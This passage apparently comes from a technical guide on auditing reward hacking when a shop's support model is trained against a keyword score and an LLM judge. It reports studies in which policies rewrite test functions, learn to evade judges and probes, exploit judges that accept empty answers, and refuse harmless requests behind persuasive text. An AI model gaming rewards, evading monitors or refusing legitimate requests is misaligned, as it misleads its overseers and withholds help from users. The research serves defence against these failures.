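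A corrected version reached 98.1% with 1,288 checks, compared with 98.2% when the program checked all 25,600 responses. The corrected version also needed 4,096 labelled examples beforehand. The inverse weighting used to correct an estimate of the average gap can also correct rewards if the program divides each audited gap by p before subtracting it from the reward. At p = 0.1, an audited word list with a gap of 0.8 would lose 8 points. Averaged over audited and unaudited lists, the reward would be 0.2, the same as if the judge had scored every list.

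This removes the need to choose F by trial and error, but it adds noise because the few audited responses receive very large corrections. Li and colleagues tested two corrections of this type on arithmetic puzzles. Both reduced hacking, but final accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with a method that used the same budget but chose which responses to audit. Random audits with that method's penalty and budget did not bring hacking close to zero.

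### Auditing when two scorers disagree

In the runs with triggered audits, Wang and colleagues had a second reward model, from a different model family, score every response. The program audited a response if the first model's score exceeded the second's by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to select 5% of the starting model's responses.

The triggered audits achieved the highest win rate of any partial audit, but they were no more efficient than random audits. They raised the win rate by 0.0026 per thousand audits, compared with 0.0028 for random audits at 5%. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the program audited 8.2% of responses. The audit count leaves out the compute needed to run the second reward model on every response. Random audits are easier to budget for because they use a fixed amount of compute.

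A policy could also learn to keep its disagreement scores just below a fixed trigger. Wang and colleagues looked for this with a method that economists use to find taxpayers who report incomes just below a threshold. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and counted how many extra responses fell just under the trigger. The excess was 3.7% with triggered audits and 0.1% with random ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the evidence for avoidance is weak. Any avoidance was also too small to stop the audit rate from rising.

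### What the judge calls cost

Suppose the shop trains its support model for 400 steps with 256 responses per step. The keyword score grades 102,400 responses, and at p = 0.1 the judge reads

256 × 400 × 0.1 = 10,240

of them, or about 26 per step. Wang and colleagues paid $0.29 for 2,100 calls to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model that they used to check their other judges. At that price, the shop's audits would cost about $1.40, and auditing every response would cost about $14. Those calls only asked for a one-letter verdict, so a judge that also reads the refund policy and writes a critique would cost more. At two cents per call, the bill would be about $205 for 10% and $2,050 for everything.

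When the judge is cheap, there is little reason to audit only 1% of responses and rely on a huge penalty. Human review may cost more than the judge. If 10% of the answers are false accepts, the judge will flag about 1,380 of the 10,240 audited responses. Rereading those at two minutes each would take a person about 46 hours.

More audits also bring diminishing returns. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the win rate rose per thousand audits by about 0.0010 at a 2% audit rate, 0.0028 at 5%, 0.0008 at 20% and 0.0003 when the trusted models scored everything. The 5% rate gave the largest gain per audit, although the total gain at 2% was so small that the per-thousand figure for that rate is mostly noise.

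### When the auditor also learns

Becker treats the chance of conviction as something the authorities can set. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a system in which the auditor is also a model in training, with rewards of its own. A solver answers questions, and the auditor decides which answers to check. In their simplest model, where checks are always right, the two are in balance when

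audit rate = solver's extra gain from a bad answer / solver's loss when caught,

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose the solver gains 0.2 from a bad answer and loses 2.5 if the auditor catches it. The balance is at an audit rate of 8%. If the loss rises to 25, the audit rate falls to 0.8%, because fewer audits are enough to deter the solver. The share of good answers stays the same, because the solver's penalty doesn't appear in the second formula. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with people in which higher punishments did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts.

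In this model, the solver and auditor don't settle at the balance point on their own, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test to expose a bug or stayed silent. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to good results.

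The share of problems that received a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while with fixed rewards it ended at about 60%. The improvement came partly from the solver declining more often, mostly on problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, 86% of the answers failed, compared with 58% across all problems. On a separate benchmark, the solver gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with simple fixed rewards but also solved fewer problems. Each result comes from a single training run.

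In one of the runs with fixed rewards, the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time by round 46. It gained 1 point for catching a bug, and lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test, but lost nothing for staying silent about a bug. As a safeguard, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a hidden random share of unflagged answers to a separate judge, so that an auditor can't hide errors by never raising a flag.

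The shop's audit rate can't collapse this way, because its program draws the sample and nobody trains the judge. But the shop could cause the same problem by cutting the audit rate when flags become rare. If the penalty stayed the same, word lists would become profitable again once p × F fell below 0.235.

### What carries over to keyword rewards

The problem of noisy penalties also applies here, because it comes from the training method and affects any reward with rare, large deductions. The shop should therefore start with the highest audit rate its budget allows, then set the penalty somewhat above the break-even point. If the program divides by the standard deviation, the shop needs more frequent audits or a different way of calculating advantages.

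Some margin is necessary because the policy may also make honest mistakes. A version of the model by Agarwal and colleagues allows for this, as well as for errors by the judge. If the policy's attempts turn out the opposite way with probability e, the condition in the shop's terms becomes

p × (1 − 2e) × (r − f) × F > 0.2.

With e = 0.1, the penalty at a 10% audit rate must exceed about 2.9 instead of 2.35.

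The values in the experiment by Wang and colleagues don't carry over to the shop. Their fines of 5, 20 and 50 apply to a different scale and grow with the size of the gap, while the shop's deduction is fixed. Their audits also supplied the standard for true quality, so there could be no false flags. A language-model judge does raise false flags, and these do more harm as F grows. The shop could still choose its expected fine the way Wang and colleagues did, by trying several values in short pilot runs and having people compare the resulting answers.

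A larger expected penalty isn't always better, since the judge may catch some kinds of bad answer less often than others. Suppose it flags 90% of bare word lists but only 60% of fluent false answers, and both have K = 1.0. At p = 0.1 and F = 2.5, the average penalty is 0.225 for the list and 0.15 for the false answer. The false answer is then still worth more than the useful one, and deterring it at this audit rate would take a penalty above about 3.6. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a larger penalty increases the advantage of cheating that the monitor tends to miss. The penalty can remove such cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than honest work, so if the judge flags fluent false answers no more often than good ones, no penalty or audit rate will deter them.

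## Which responses should be audited, and what does a penalty do in group-based training?

So far, the shop's program has given every answer the same chance of an audit. This is easy to run, but a wrong reward can change the policy a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the other answers in its group. Li and colleagues worked out which audits change training most and tested the idea on two tasks. Auditing well-chosen groups nearly eliminated reward hacking, while random audits with the same penalty and the same share of responses to audit left roughly 36% to 56% of responses as false accepts.

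### Two tasks that a model can fake

In both tasks, a weak check gives a reward of *a* to a response that passes, *b* to a well-formed response that fails, and 0 to a malformed one. A strong check can determine whether a pass is genuine, but the program runs it on only a fraction of the passes.

The first task uses programming problems from the website LeetCode, in an environment that Wong and colleagues built. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing the tests, so a = 3.5 and b = 0.5. The model can exploit a loophole by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. The strong check runs the real tests.

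The second task comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It presents the arithmetic game Countdown as two code files, one for the solution and one for the test. Instead of finding an expression that reaches the target number, the model can change the target in its own file to match its expression's result. Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues first tested learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, is the model Li and colleagues used for this task. Here a = 1.2 and b = 0.2.

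The LeetCode experiment used Qwen3-4B, with 16 responses to each of 16 problems per step. The Countdown experiment used 8 responses to each of 32 problems. Both started from models that already produced false accepts about a quarter of the time and trained them for 40 more steps.

### Where a false accept gains most

Suppose m of the n responses in a group pass, and the rest earn b. The group average is b + (a − b)m/n, so each pass lies (a − b)(n − m)/n above it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of

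√((n − 1)(n − m) / (nm)).

The rewards a and b cancel, so only the number of passes matters. (This version of the standard deviation divides by n − 1 instead of n, which makes advantages slightly smaller than in the earlier kettle examples.) For a group of 16:

| Passes in the group (m) | Advantage of each pass |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

Training therefore reinforces a false accept three times as strongly when 4 of the 16 responses pass as when 12 do. Few passes usually mean the prompt is hard for the policy. A rare genuine success on such a prompt should be strongly reinforced, but training reinforces a false accept just as strongly.

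Audits in low-pass groups also find more false accepts. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of audits in the groups with the fewest passes found one, compared with 44% to 46% of audits in randomly chosen groups.

### Removing the push or reversing it

Once an audit catches a false accept, the obvious correction is to give it the reward of an ordinary failure, b. Consider a LeetCode group with four false accepts and 12 failures, where the program catches all four. The table shows the advantages for several choices of the caught responses' new reward:

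| Reward after the audit | False accept, not divided | False accept, divided | Failure, divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 (no change) | +2.25 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 2.0 (half the extra reward) | +1.13 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (b) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (2b − a) | −2.25 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With a reward of b, all 16 responses score the same, so the group has no effect on training and does not discourage cheating. The policy still learns to cheat from unaudited groups.

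A partial discount is worse. Halving the extra reward halves how strongly training reinforces the four false accepts, unless training divides by the standard deviation. In that case the discount has no effect, because the spread of rewards shrinks by the same factor and the false accepts still score highest in the group.

Li and colleagues call the reward 2b − a the reflected penalty. It is as far below b as a is above it, and it flips the sign of every advantage in this group. When the program divides by the standard deviation, any reward below b has practically the same effect in a group like this one. In one LeetCode run, a reward of −0.25 for caught false accepts worked as well as −2.5.

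The reversal also reinforces the 12 failures, since they are now the best responses in the group. The policy learns to fail honestly, but it can't learn to solve the problem from a group that contains no correct solutions.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

The resulting method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes. At each step, the program counts the passes in the batch and sets the audit budget to a fixed fraction of that count. It leaves out groups with no passes, sorts the rest by number of passes, and audits every pass in each group until the next group would exceed the budget. It then audits that group with a probability chosen so that, on average, the audits use the whole budget.

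For example, suppose four groups have 2, 5, 9 and 14 passes, and the budget is a third of the 30 passes, or 10 audits. The program audits the first two groups, which takes 7 audits. The third group needs 9 and only 3 are left, so the program audits it with probability 3/9 and never audits the fourth.

Li and colleagues prove that auditing low-pass groups first is best if an audit in a low-pass group lowers the total advantage of false accepts by at least as much as an audit in a high-pass group. The best order is the one that makes this total as negative as possible after the audits. The proof covers methods that choose whole groups by their pass counts and give every caught false accept the same reward.

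The condition could fail if the passes in high-pass groups were much more likely to be fake. On saved batches from both tasks, low-pass-first was the best choice in 123 of 144 comparisons and very close to the best in the other 21.

### Results on programming problems

The table gives the share of responses that were false accepts in the last ten of the 40 steps. Every audited run used the reflected penalty of −2.5. Budgets are expressed as fractions of the passes.

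| Choice of audits | Budget | False accepts | Audits per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 53% | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 0.33 | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 0.33 | 36–52% | about 2,580 |
| Fewest passes first | 0.33 | 0–0.2% | about 1,350 |
| Fewest passes first | 0.2 | 0.1–0.3% | about 840 |
| Fewest passes first | 0.1 | 40–45% | about 800 |

Low-pass-first auditing removed almost all hacking within about ten steps. On new problems, models trained this way cheated in at most 0.3% of responses, compared with 49% to 62% for models trained with groups audited in random order. Both solved about the same share of new problems correctly. The runs with a budget of 0.33 cover three random seeds each, and those with smaller budgets cover two.

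Cutting the audit budget to 0.1 barely reduced the total number of audits. The budget scales with the number of passes, including fake ones, so when the audits failed to suppress hacking, the program had to keep running them. A budget of 0.2 used about as many audits in total and suppressed the hacking.

Random group audits fail here because they don't reach enough groups. In a group whose passes are all fake, a full audit changes their advantage from +1.68 to −1.68. If the program audits a third of such groups, the average advantage is still +0.56, and it becomes negative only when the program audits more than half of them. A larger penalty doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase.

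The random audits of single passes, which are closest to the shop's design, also failed. A false accept that is audited a third of the time earns about 1.5 on average, compared with 3.5 for a correct program and 0.5 for an honest failure, so cheating is still the model's best option on a problem it can't solve.

The shop's penalty must also be large enough for hard questions. If the policy's only real alternative is "A refund can take some days", the bare list scores 0.6 higher before any penalty, instead of 0.2. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the penalty must then exceed about 6.7.

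A very large penalty helped random audits of single passes in LeetCode, but not reliably. With a reward of −11.5 for caught false accepts and a budget of 0.4, hacking nearly disappeared in one run but climbed back to 13.7% in another. Random audits of whole groups with the same settings failed in both runs. At a budget of 0.1, even low-pass-first auditing with this penalty kept hacking low only briefly. The hacking rate was 2.0% around the middle of the run and 10.2% at the end, and it reached 44.9% within ten steps when Li and colleagues continued training.

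Choosing the right groups also isn't enough if the penalty only removes the push. To test this, the program audited a fixed eight groups per step, with one run for each setting:

| Groups audited | Reward for a caught false accept | False accepts | Audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 at random | 0.5 | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |

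Even when the program audited every pass, a reward of 0.5 left 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% false accepts in three runs, while the reflected penalty left none. When the penalty was too light, cheating also spread to groups with more passes. The share of false accepts in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, so the lowest-pass groups no longer contained more of them than random groups did.

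### Correct answers that also cheat

The rate of false accepts understates how much cheating remained under random audits. When groups were audited in random order, 84% to 95% of responses in the last ten steps supplied their own test function. Many of those programs also solved the problem, so they passed the strong check and kept their full reward. With low-pass-first auditing, at most 0.4% of responses supplied their own test function.

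The unnecessary cheating matters more on harder problems. One set of models trained with random group audits tried to cheat on almost all new problems, easy or hard. Only 1.9% of responses were false accepts on the easiest third, because the programs were usually right anyway, compared with 31.8% on the hardest third.

The same thing could happen at the shop. The policy might end a useful answer with "Refund policy: receipt, days, card." This raises K from 0.8 to 1.0, and a judge would probably still rate the answer as helpful, so the program wouldn't flag it. The policy would then already be adding the word list routinely by the time a customer asked something it couldn't answer.

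### The arithmetic game and the cost of noise

On Countdown, low-pass-first auditing with a budget of 0.28 reduced false accepts to 0.08% in the first run. Auditing groups in random order left them at 50.1%, used 69% more audits, and produced a model that solved 5.3 percentage points fewer new problems.

Li and colleagues used this task to test inverse-probability corrections, which divide each correction by the audit rate. With an audit budget of 0.28, a caught response's reward falls from 1.2 to −5.9, compared with −0.8 in a full audit.

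This kept false accepts below 1% at the end of every run, but it caused the accuracy loss mentioned earlier, 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points on new problems. A second version, which corrected the advantages of whole groups instead of single rewards, lowered accuracy by 8.0 to 11.5 points. Some models had started writing answers that ran past the length limit, but doubling the limit made almost none of the unfinished answers correct.

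These corrections try to reproduce a full audit on average. A real full audit did about as well as low-pass-first auditing, which used only 28% as many audits, so that aim doesn't explain the loss. Li and colleagues conclude that the loss came from the noise in the corrections and from how the program distributed the audits. In one run, they kept the second correction but gave low-pass groups a higher chance of an audit, which recovered 6.8 points. On LeetCode, the second correction had no detectable effect on accuracy. However, accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so the comparison could easily have missed a loss.

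The projected correction from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* worked well on digit translation but did much worse here, ending with 64.8% false accepts. Li and colleagues had to adapt it to a different training set-up, so this result doesn't show that the original method would fail.

### What one huge penalty does to the rest of the group

The inverse-probability correction for single rewards worked only without division by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues added the division, 19.1% of responses were still false accepts at the end of the run. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds a similar difference for rewards with random errors. Its correction is exactly unbiased without the division but generally only approximate with it.

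If a group contains eight bare word lists with the same reward, their advantages are all zero. If the program catches one and lowers its reward, its advantage becomes −2.47 and each of the other seven gets +0.35, whatever the size of the penalty. Training then moves the model away from one bare list and towards the other seven. If the lists are nearly identical, these two effects largely cancel out.

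In a mixed group, a huge penalty blurs the differences between the other responses, as in the earlier kettle example. Suppose a Countdown group has four false accepts and four failures, and the program catches one false accept and gives it −5.9:

| Response | Advantage before the audit | Advantage after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught false accept | +0.94 | −2.42 |
| The other three false accepts | +0.94 | +0.59 |
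| Failures | −0.94 | +0.17 |

The three uncaught false accepts still have the highest advantage in the group. With a larger penalty, the advantages of all seven uncaught responses would approach +0.35, whether or not they were false accepts. Averaged over every possible selection of responses to audit, the total advantage of the false accepts in this group is close to zero. Auditing every response would have made it strongly negative.

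Auditing the whole group avoids this problem because no false accept is left unaudited to benefit from another's penalty. It doesn't always give the best results, as the runs with a reward of −11.5 show. In Countdown, low-pass-first auditing worked with and without the division, and the models trained without the division were more accurate but wrote longer responses.

### Why random audits did well elsewhere

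Wang and colleagues found that random audits were as efficient per audit as audits triggered by disagreement between two reward models. This doesn't contradict the LeetCode results, because the two studies used different criteria to choose what to audit. The disagreement trigger picks responses whose scores look inflated, while low-pass-first auditing picks groups where a wrong reward would have the most influence, without examining the responses.

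The training also differed. Wang and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty had a larger effect, and they raised the penalty whenever they lowered the audit rate. Their rewards were graded, their runs lasted 600 steps, and they measured how much the answers improved. The LeetCode runs had a fixed penalty, rewards with only a few possible values, and a policy that already cheated. In those runs, random audits with an audit budget of a third were too weak from the start. Nobody has run both selection methods in the same set-up, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

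If the shop's program divides by the standard deviation, its situation is closer to the LeetCode experiment, and purely random audits at p = 0.1 are risky. The shop could remove the division. If it keeps the division, it should choose which groups to audit.

### Turning a keyword score into a pass or fail

The low-pass-first rule counts passes, but a keyword score has several levels, so the shop would need a cutoff. It could count K of at least 0.8 as a pass worth 1 and anything lower as a failure worth 0. The reflected penalty would then be 2 × 0 − 1 = −1. In the kettle group, the bare list and the useful answer both pass, so each has an advantage of +0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. If the judge reads both and flags only the list, the advantages become −1 for the list, +1 for the useful answer and 0 for the two weak answers.

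With this pass mark, the bare list no longer earns more than the useful answer before the audit. The policy also can't gain by adding a fifth word to an answer that already has four. *CoRPO* (2025) describes another weakness of graded scores: a poor response can get a positive advantage because the rest of its group is worse. An answer with three of the five words would be reinforced in a group where the others have one or two. With a pass mark of 0.8, that whole group would fail and have no effect.

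A pass mark of 0.8 removes partial credit, so a policy that rarely gets four words right would learn slowly or not at all, as happened with the film quotation. The pass mark would also reject a good answer that says "money back" instead of "refund" and misses one other word, so the shop should fix its word list first.

If the shop wants to keep the graded score, it can calculate the penalty separately for each group. Li and colleagues show that a caught response's advantage changes sign but keeps its size if its new reward is twice the average of the other responses minus its old reward. The formula also works for several false accepts if they all had the same reward, with the average taken over only the remaining responses. For the bare list, the new reward is 2 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. The list's advantage goes from +0.3 to −0.3, and the advantages of the other three answers each rise by 0.2,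 so the differences between them stay the same. But the judge must read every response that might be a false accept before the program can calculate the penalty, and no one has tested this penalty in training.

Whole-group audits also can't help once every answer in a group is a bare list. If the judge flags all 16, they all get the same lower reward, so every advantage is still zero. The shop would need to start auditing while the policy still writes some real answers. The published runs don't show how long the effect lasts, since they covered only 40 steps with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters.

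### When the strong check is a judge

Li and colleagues assumed that the strong check makes no mistakes, but a language-model judge makes some, and they do the most harm in the groups that this method audits first. Suppose four of 16 answers to a hard question pass and all four are useful. Each has an advantage of +1.68. If the judge wrongly flags one and its reward drops to 2b − a, its advantage becomes −2.25. Training then strongly discourages one of the few good answers the policy has found.

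The judge may also make the same mistake on several answers in a group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.53 between automatic checks' errors on answers to the same prompt, using answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the judge misreads the shop's rule on opened boxes, it could flag every correct answer to a question about them. The audit would then reverse the rewards across the whole group and teach the policy to avoid the right answer. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that a judge that is accurate before training may not stay reliable once a policy trains against it.

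When the judge has flagged every pass in a group, one safeguard is to have a person or a stronger judge review the group before reversing it. The shop should also audit a small random sample across all groups. Low-pass-first auditing gives most high-pass groups no chance of an audit, so its results can't be used to estimate the overall rate of false accepts. Word lists that succeed on easy questions could also spread unnoticed.

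## Does the check hold when the policy is trained against the judge?

Once a flag lowers the reward, the policy gains from any bad answer that the judge wrongly passes. In the shop's example, auditing 10% of answers with a penalty of 2.5 makes the bare word list earn less on average than the useful answer, which averages 0.788. But a fluent false answer that contains all five words still earns 1.0 if the judge never flags it.

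The judge's catch rate can therefore fall during training even though the judge never changes. Suppose 90% of the false accepts at the start are bare lists, which the judge catches 90% of the time, and the other 10% are fluent false answers, which it catches 30% of the time. Its overall catch rate is 84%. If training eliminates the lists and leaves the fluent false answers, the catch rate drops to 30%, a drop that could not have been predicted from a test on the starting model's answers.

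### A judge that read every response

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with loopholes. The policy found the loopholes during training, without prompts or examples that encouraged it to cheat. They repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds.

| Task | Reward | Loophole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming problems | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The policy can replace the function that runs the tests |
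| Medical questions | 1.0 for agreeing with a doctor's answer | 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion |
| Short biographies | Scores for correctness, detail and quality | Detail counts double |

The detail score for biographies is the closest of these rewards to a keyword score. It counts the factual claims in an answer, up to 15, whether or not they are true.

For the programming task, the judge was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, which read every response and rated how strongly it showed reward hacking. Its instructions described how the program graded responses but didn't mention the loophole. The researchers set the threshold so that the judge would flag no more than about 5% of honest responses. Each flag subtracted 3.0 from the reward, as much as passing the tests added. They counted a run as reward hacking if hacks outnumbered correct responses, or if the share of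 correct responses fell below half its starting level.

With this plain penalty, most of the programming runs still ended in reward hacking. The trained models solved slightly more problems than the starting model, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole.

The hacks had come to look more legitimate. The share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a judge to 29% with one, even though the judge was instructed not to take such explanations at face value. Output that made the code look tested also became more common. But each feature was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single trick explains the failure.

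The same responses also misled other judges. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Three models not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on those runs.

### Why random errors did less harm

To separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of evasion, Wong and colleagues simulated judges by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the responses' true labels. The simulated judges with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real judges that had been equally or more accurate before training.

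Part of the explanation is the average reward. When hacking took off, an honest attempt solved the problem about 35% of the time. With a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, so hacking didn't pay. The same arithmetic gives the other two rows of this table:

| Judge | Hack | Honest attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |
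| Random errors, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B, before training | 1.48 | 1.45 |

Before training, Qwen3 235B caught about 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of other responses. At those rates, hacking and honest attempts earned almost the same average reward, so even a small drop in the catch rate would make hacking the better strategy. If the catch rate fell to 30%, a hack would earn an average reward of 2.6.

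However, average reward can't explain why the judge with 70% accuracy did so well, since hacking got a higher average reward than honest work there too. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of the errors. The policy can't make random misses more likely by changing what it writes. But a real judge repeatedly misses certain kinds of response, and training can make those responses more common.

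This is a reason for the shop to distrust a single accuracy figure. The shop would learn more by sorting the judge's mistakes by type. A judge that misses 15% of each kind of bad answer may be safer than one that misses 5% of bad answers overall but passes nearly all the fluent false ones.

### Too little pressure and too much

A penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the reward the policy gains by hacking. When the penalty was small or the judge flagged few responses, the policy learned to hack despite the penalty, without first learning to evade the judge. Across the settings Wong and colleagues compared, hacking became less common as the penalty made up more of the total reward.

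If the penalty dominates the reward, training mainly teaches the policy to avoid flags. Most of the evidence for this comes from probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations instead of its text. Under stronger penalties, policies shifted their activations more, so that the probe no longer recognised hacks. When the penalty scaled with the probe's score, up to twice the reward for passing the tests, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Many were short programs that made no attempt at the problem. They earned almost nothing, but still more than a response with a large deduction.

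The shop's check could have the same weakness. Suppose the judge reads every answer to a hard question and flags both a bare list and, by mistake, a useful answer. Their rewards drop to −1.5 and −1.7. A reply such as "Please contact us" contains none of the five words, so its keyword score is 0 and its gap can never be large enough to trigger a flag. That reply then has the highest reward of the three. This would rarely happen with scattered audits at p = 0.1, but it is more likely if the program audits whole groups.

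Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor can get worse at detecting hacks during training even when the policy seems not to be hacking. In one run with a very sensitive probe, hacking never became widespread, but the probe caught 48% of a fixed set of known hacks after training, down from 89% before. The policy had learned to avoid setting off the probe's many false alarms, and the same change made real hacks harder for the probe to detect.

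Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them brought no benefit when judges did the flagging. Even with perfect labels, four of the ten runs still ended in hacking. A program that solved the problem and also replaced the tests didn't count as a hack, so it stayed in training and the policy kept learning to replace the tests.

### What made the judge hold up better

A stronger judge helped, although testing the judges before training wouldn't have shown which was stronger. On a fixed set of programs, Qwen3 235B classified 85.7% correctly and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, classified 85.2%. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy as the policy changed. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end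 of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a judge, every run ended in hacking on a set where the starting model solved 20% of attempts, compared with 60% of runs on a set where it solved 49%. Hacking also took hold about 70 steps later on the easier set. Doubling the length of training there made almost no difference, so the easier problems prevented some hacking rather than only delaying it. When the policy often solves problems honestly, a hack's reward is closer to the average for its group, so training reinforces it less.

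Wong and colleagues applied these findings to the other two tasks. They used a more capable judge, lowered the flag threshold so that the judge caught more hacks, and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. On the medical questions, hacking fell by 23.2 percentage points compared with training without a judge. It fell to the level of models trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance.

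The difference was much larger for biographies. The plain judge penalty had not reduced hacking at all, but the improved version cut it by 86.2 points:

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no judge | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, plain judge penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
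| Loophole, improved judge penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Both the lower threshold and the better judge were necessary for this result, but correctness still reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 for models whose reward had no loophole. Fixing the reward worked better than checking it with a judge, which is another reason to improve the word list first.

A lower threshold also produces more false flags. In the shop's break-even formula, the deterrent depends on the catch rate r minus the false-flag rate f, so a lower threshold strengthens it only if r rises by more than f. If r goes from 0.6 to 0.9 while f goes from 0.05 to 0.2, the penalty needed at p = 0.1 drops from about 3.6 to 2.9, but four times as many good answers receive it.

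### What sampling might change

The judge read every response in these experiments. Nobody has tested how quickly a policy learns to evade a judge that reads only a sample, so the effects of sampling can only be inferred.

Sampling alone probably doesn't make evasion less worthwhile. An answer that is never flagged avoids the average penalty, which is 0.225 for the bare list with 10% audits and a penalty F of 2.5. The same average penalty deters the policy from writing the list. If the shop audits less often and raises F to compensate, both the deterrent and the gain from evasion stay the same.

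Evasion might take longer to learn, because the policy gets less information about the judge. In a batch of 256, only about 26 answers reach the judge, and a new way of avoiding flags helps only when the judge audits an answer that uses it. For the same reason, the shop would also take longer to notice the evasion.

The clearest advantage of sampling may be its lower cost. Instead of running a cheap judge on every answer, the shop could spend the same amount running a judge that costs ten times as much on a tenth of them. The more capable judges held up better in training, so this could be worth more than full coverage. The saving is useful only if the audits are frequent enough to deter hacking.

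### Judges that accept empty answers

Other studies used the judge's verdict as the whole reward, which puts more optimization pressure on the judge than a cross-check does. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such training run, in which the policy learned to write only a stock phrase that announces a solution. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them.

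They then tested ten answers without any content, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. The judge had the correct answer to compare with each time. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed run, accepted 66.8% of these answers on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts didn't reliably help.

Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge to reject empty answers. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples of judging. A judge with 7 billion parameters trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average, and it still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.90). The fragments didn't include any of the ten test answers, so the judge had learned more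 than a list of banned phrases. The shop could retrain its own judge with bare word lists and fluent false answers as the negative examples.

The models in that test are now old, but the problem hasn't disappeared. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one bare symbol as the correct answer to 84.7% of maths problems. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted almost none of the 14 kinds of empty answer they tried. A developer has to test the particular judge, because its size and release date don't reliably predict whether it will accept empty answers.

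An empty answer would gain nothing from the shop's check. It contains no keywords, so K = 0, and the judge can lower a reward but never raise it. The policy earns a high reward only if its answer satisfies the word list and the judge doesn't lower the reward, so the danger lies in answers that meet both conditions.

### When a better judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are more reliable when policies are trained against them. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its ratings. Then they trained policies against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b rate the policies' outputs.

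Every policy trained against a judge that gave its score directly ended up reward hacking. Each policy's score from the training judge kept rising while its rating from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though later with larger judges.

Policies trained against reasoning judges also earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the most successful policy had learned to refuse harmless requests and surround the refusals with text that made them look correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above several leading models of the time. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times did not fix the problem.

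The shop's check could fail in the same way. The earlier false answer, that the shop has no refund policy for kettles, is also an unjustified refusal that sounds authoritative, and it contains all five keywords. Even a strong judge would be unlikely to reject it without access to the shop's real policy.

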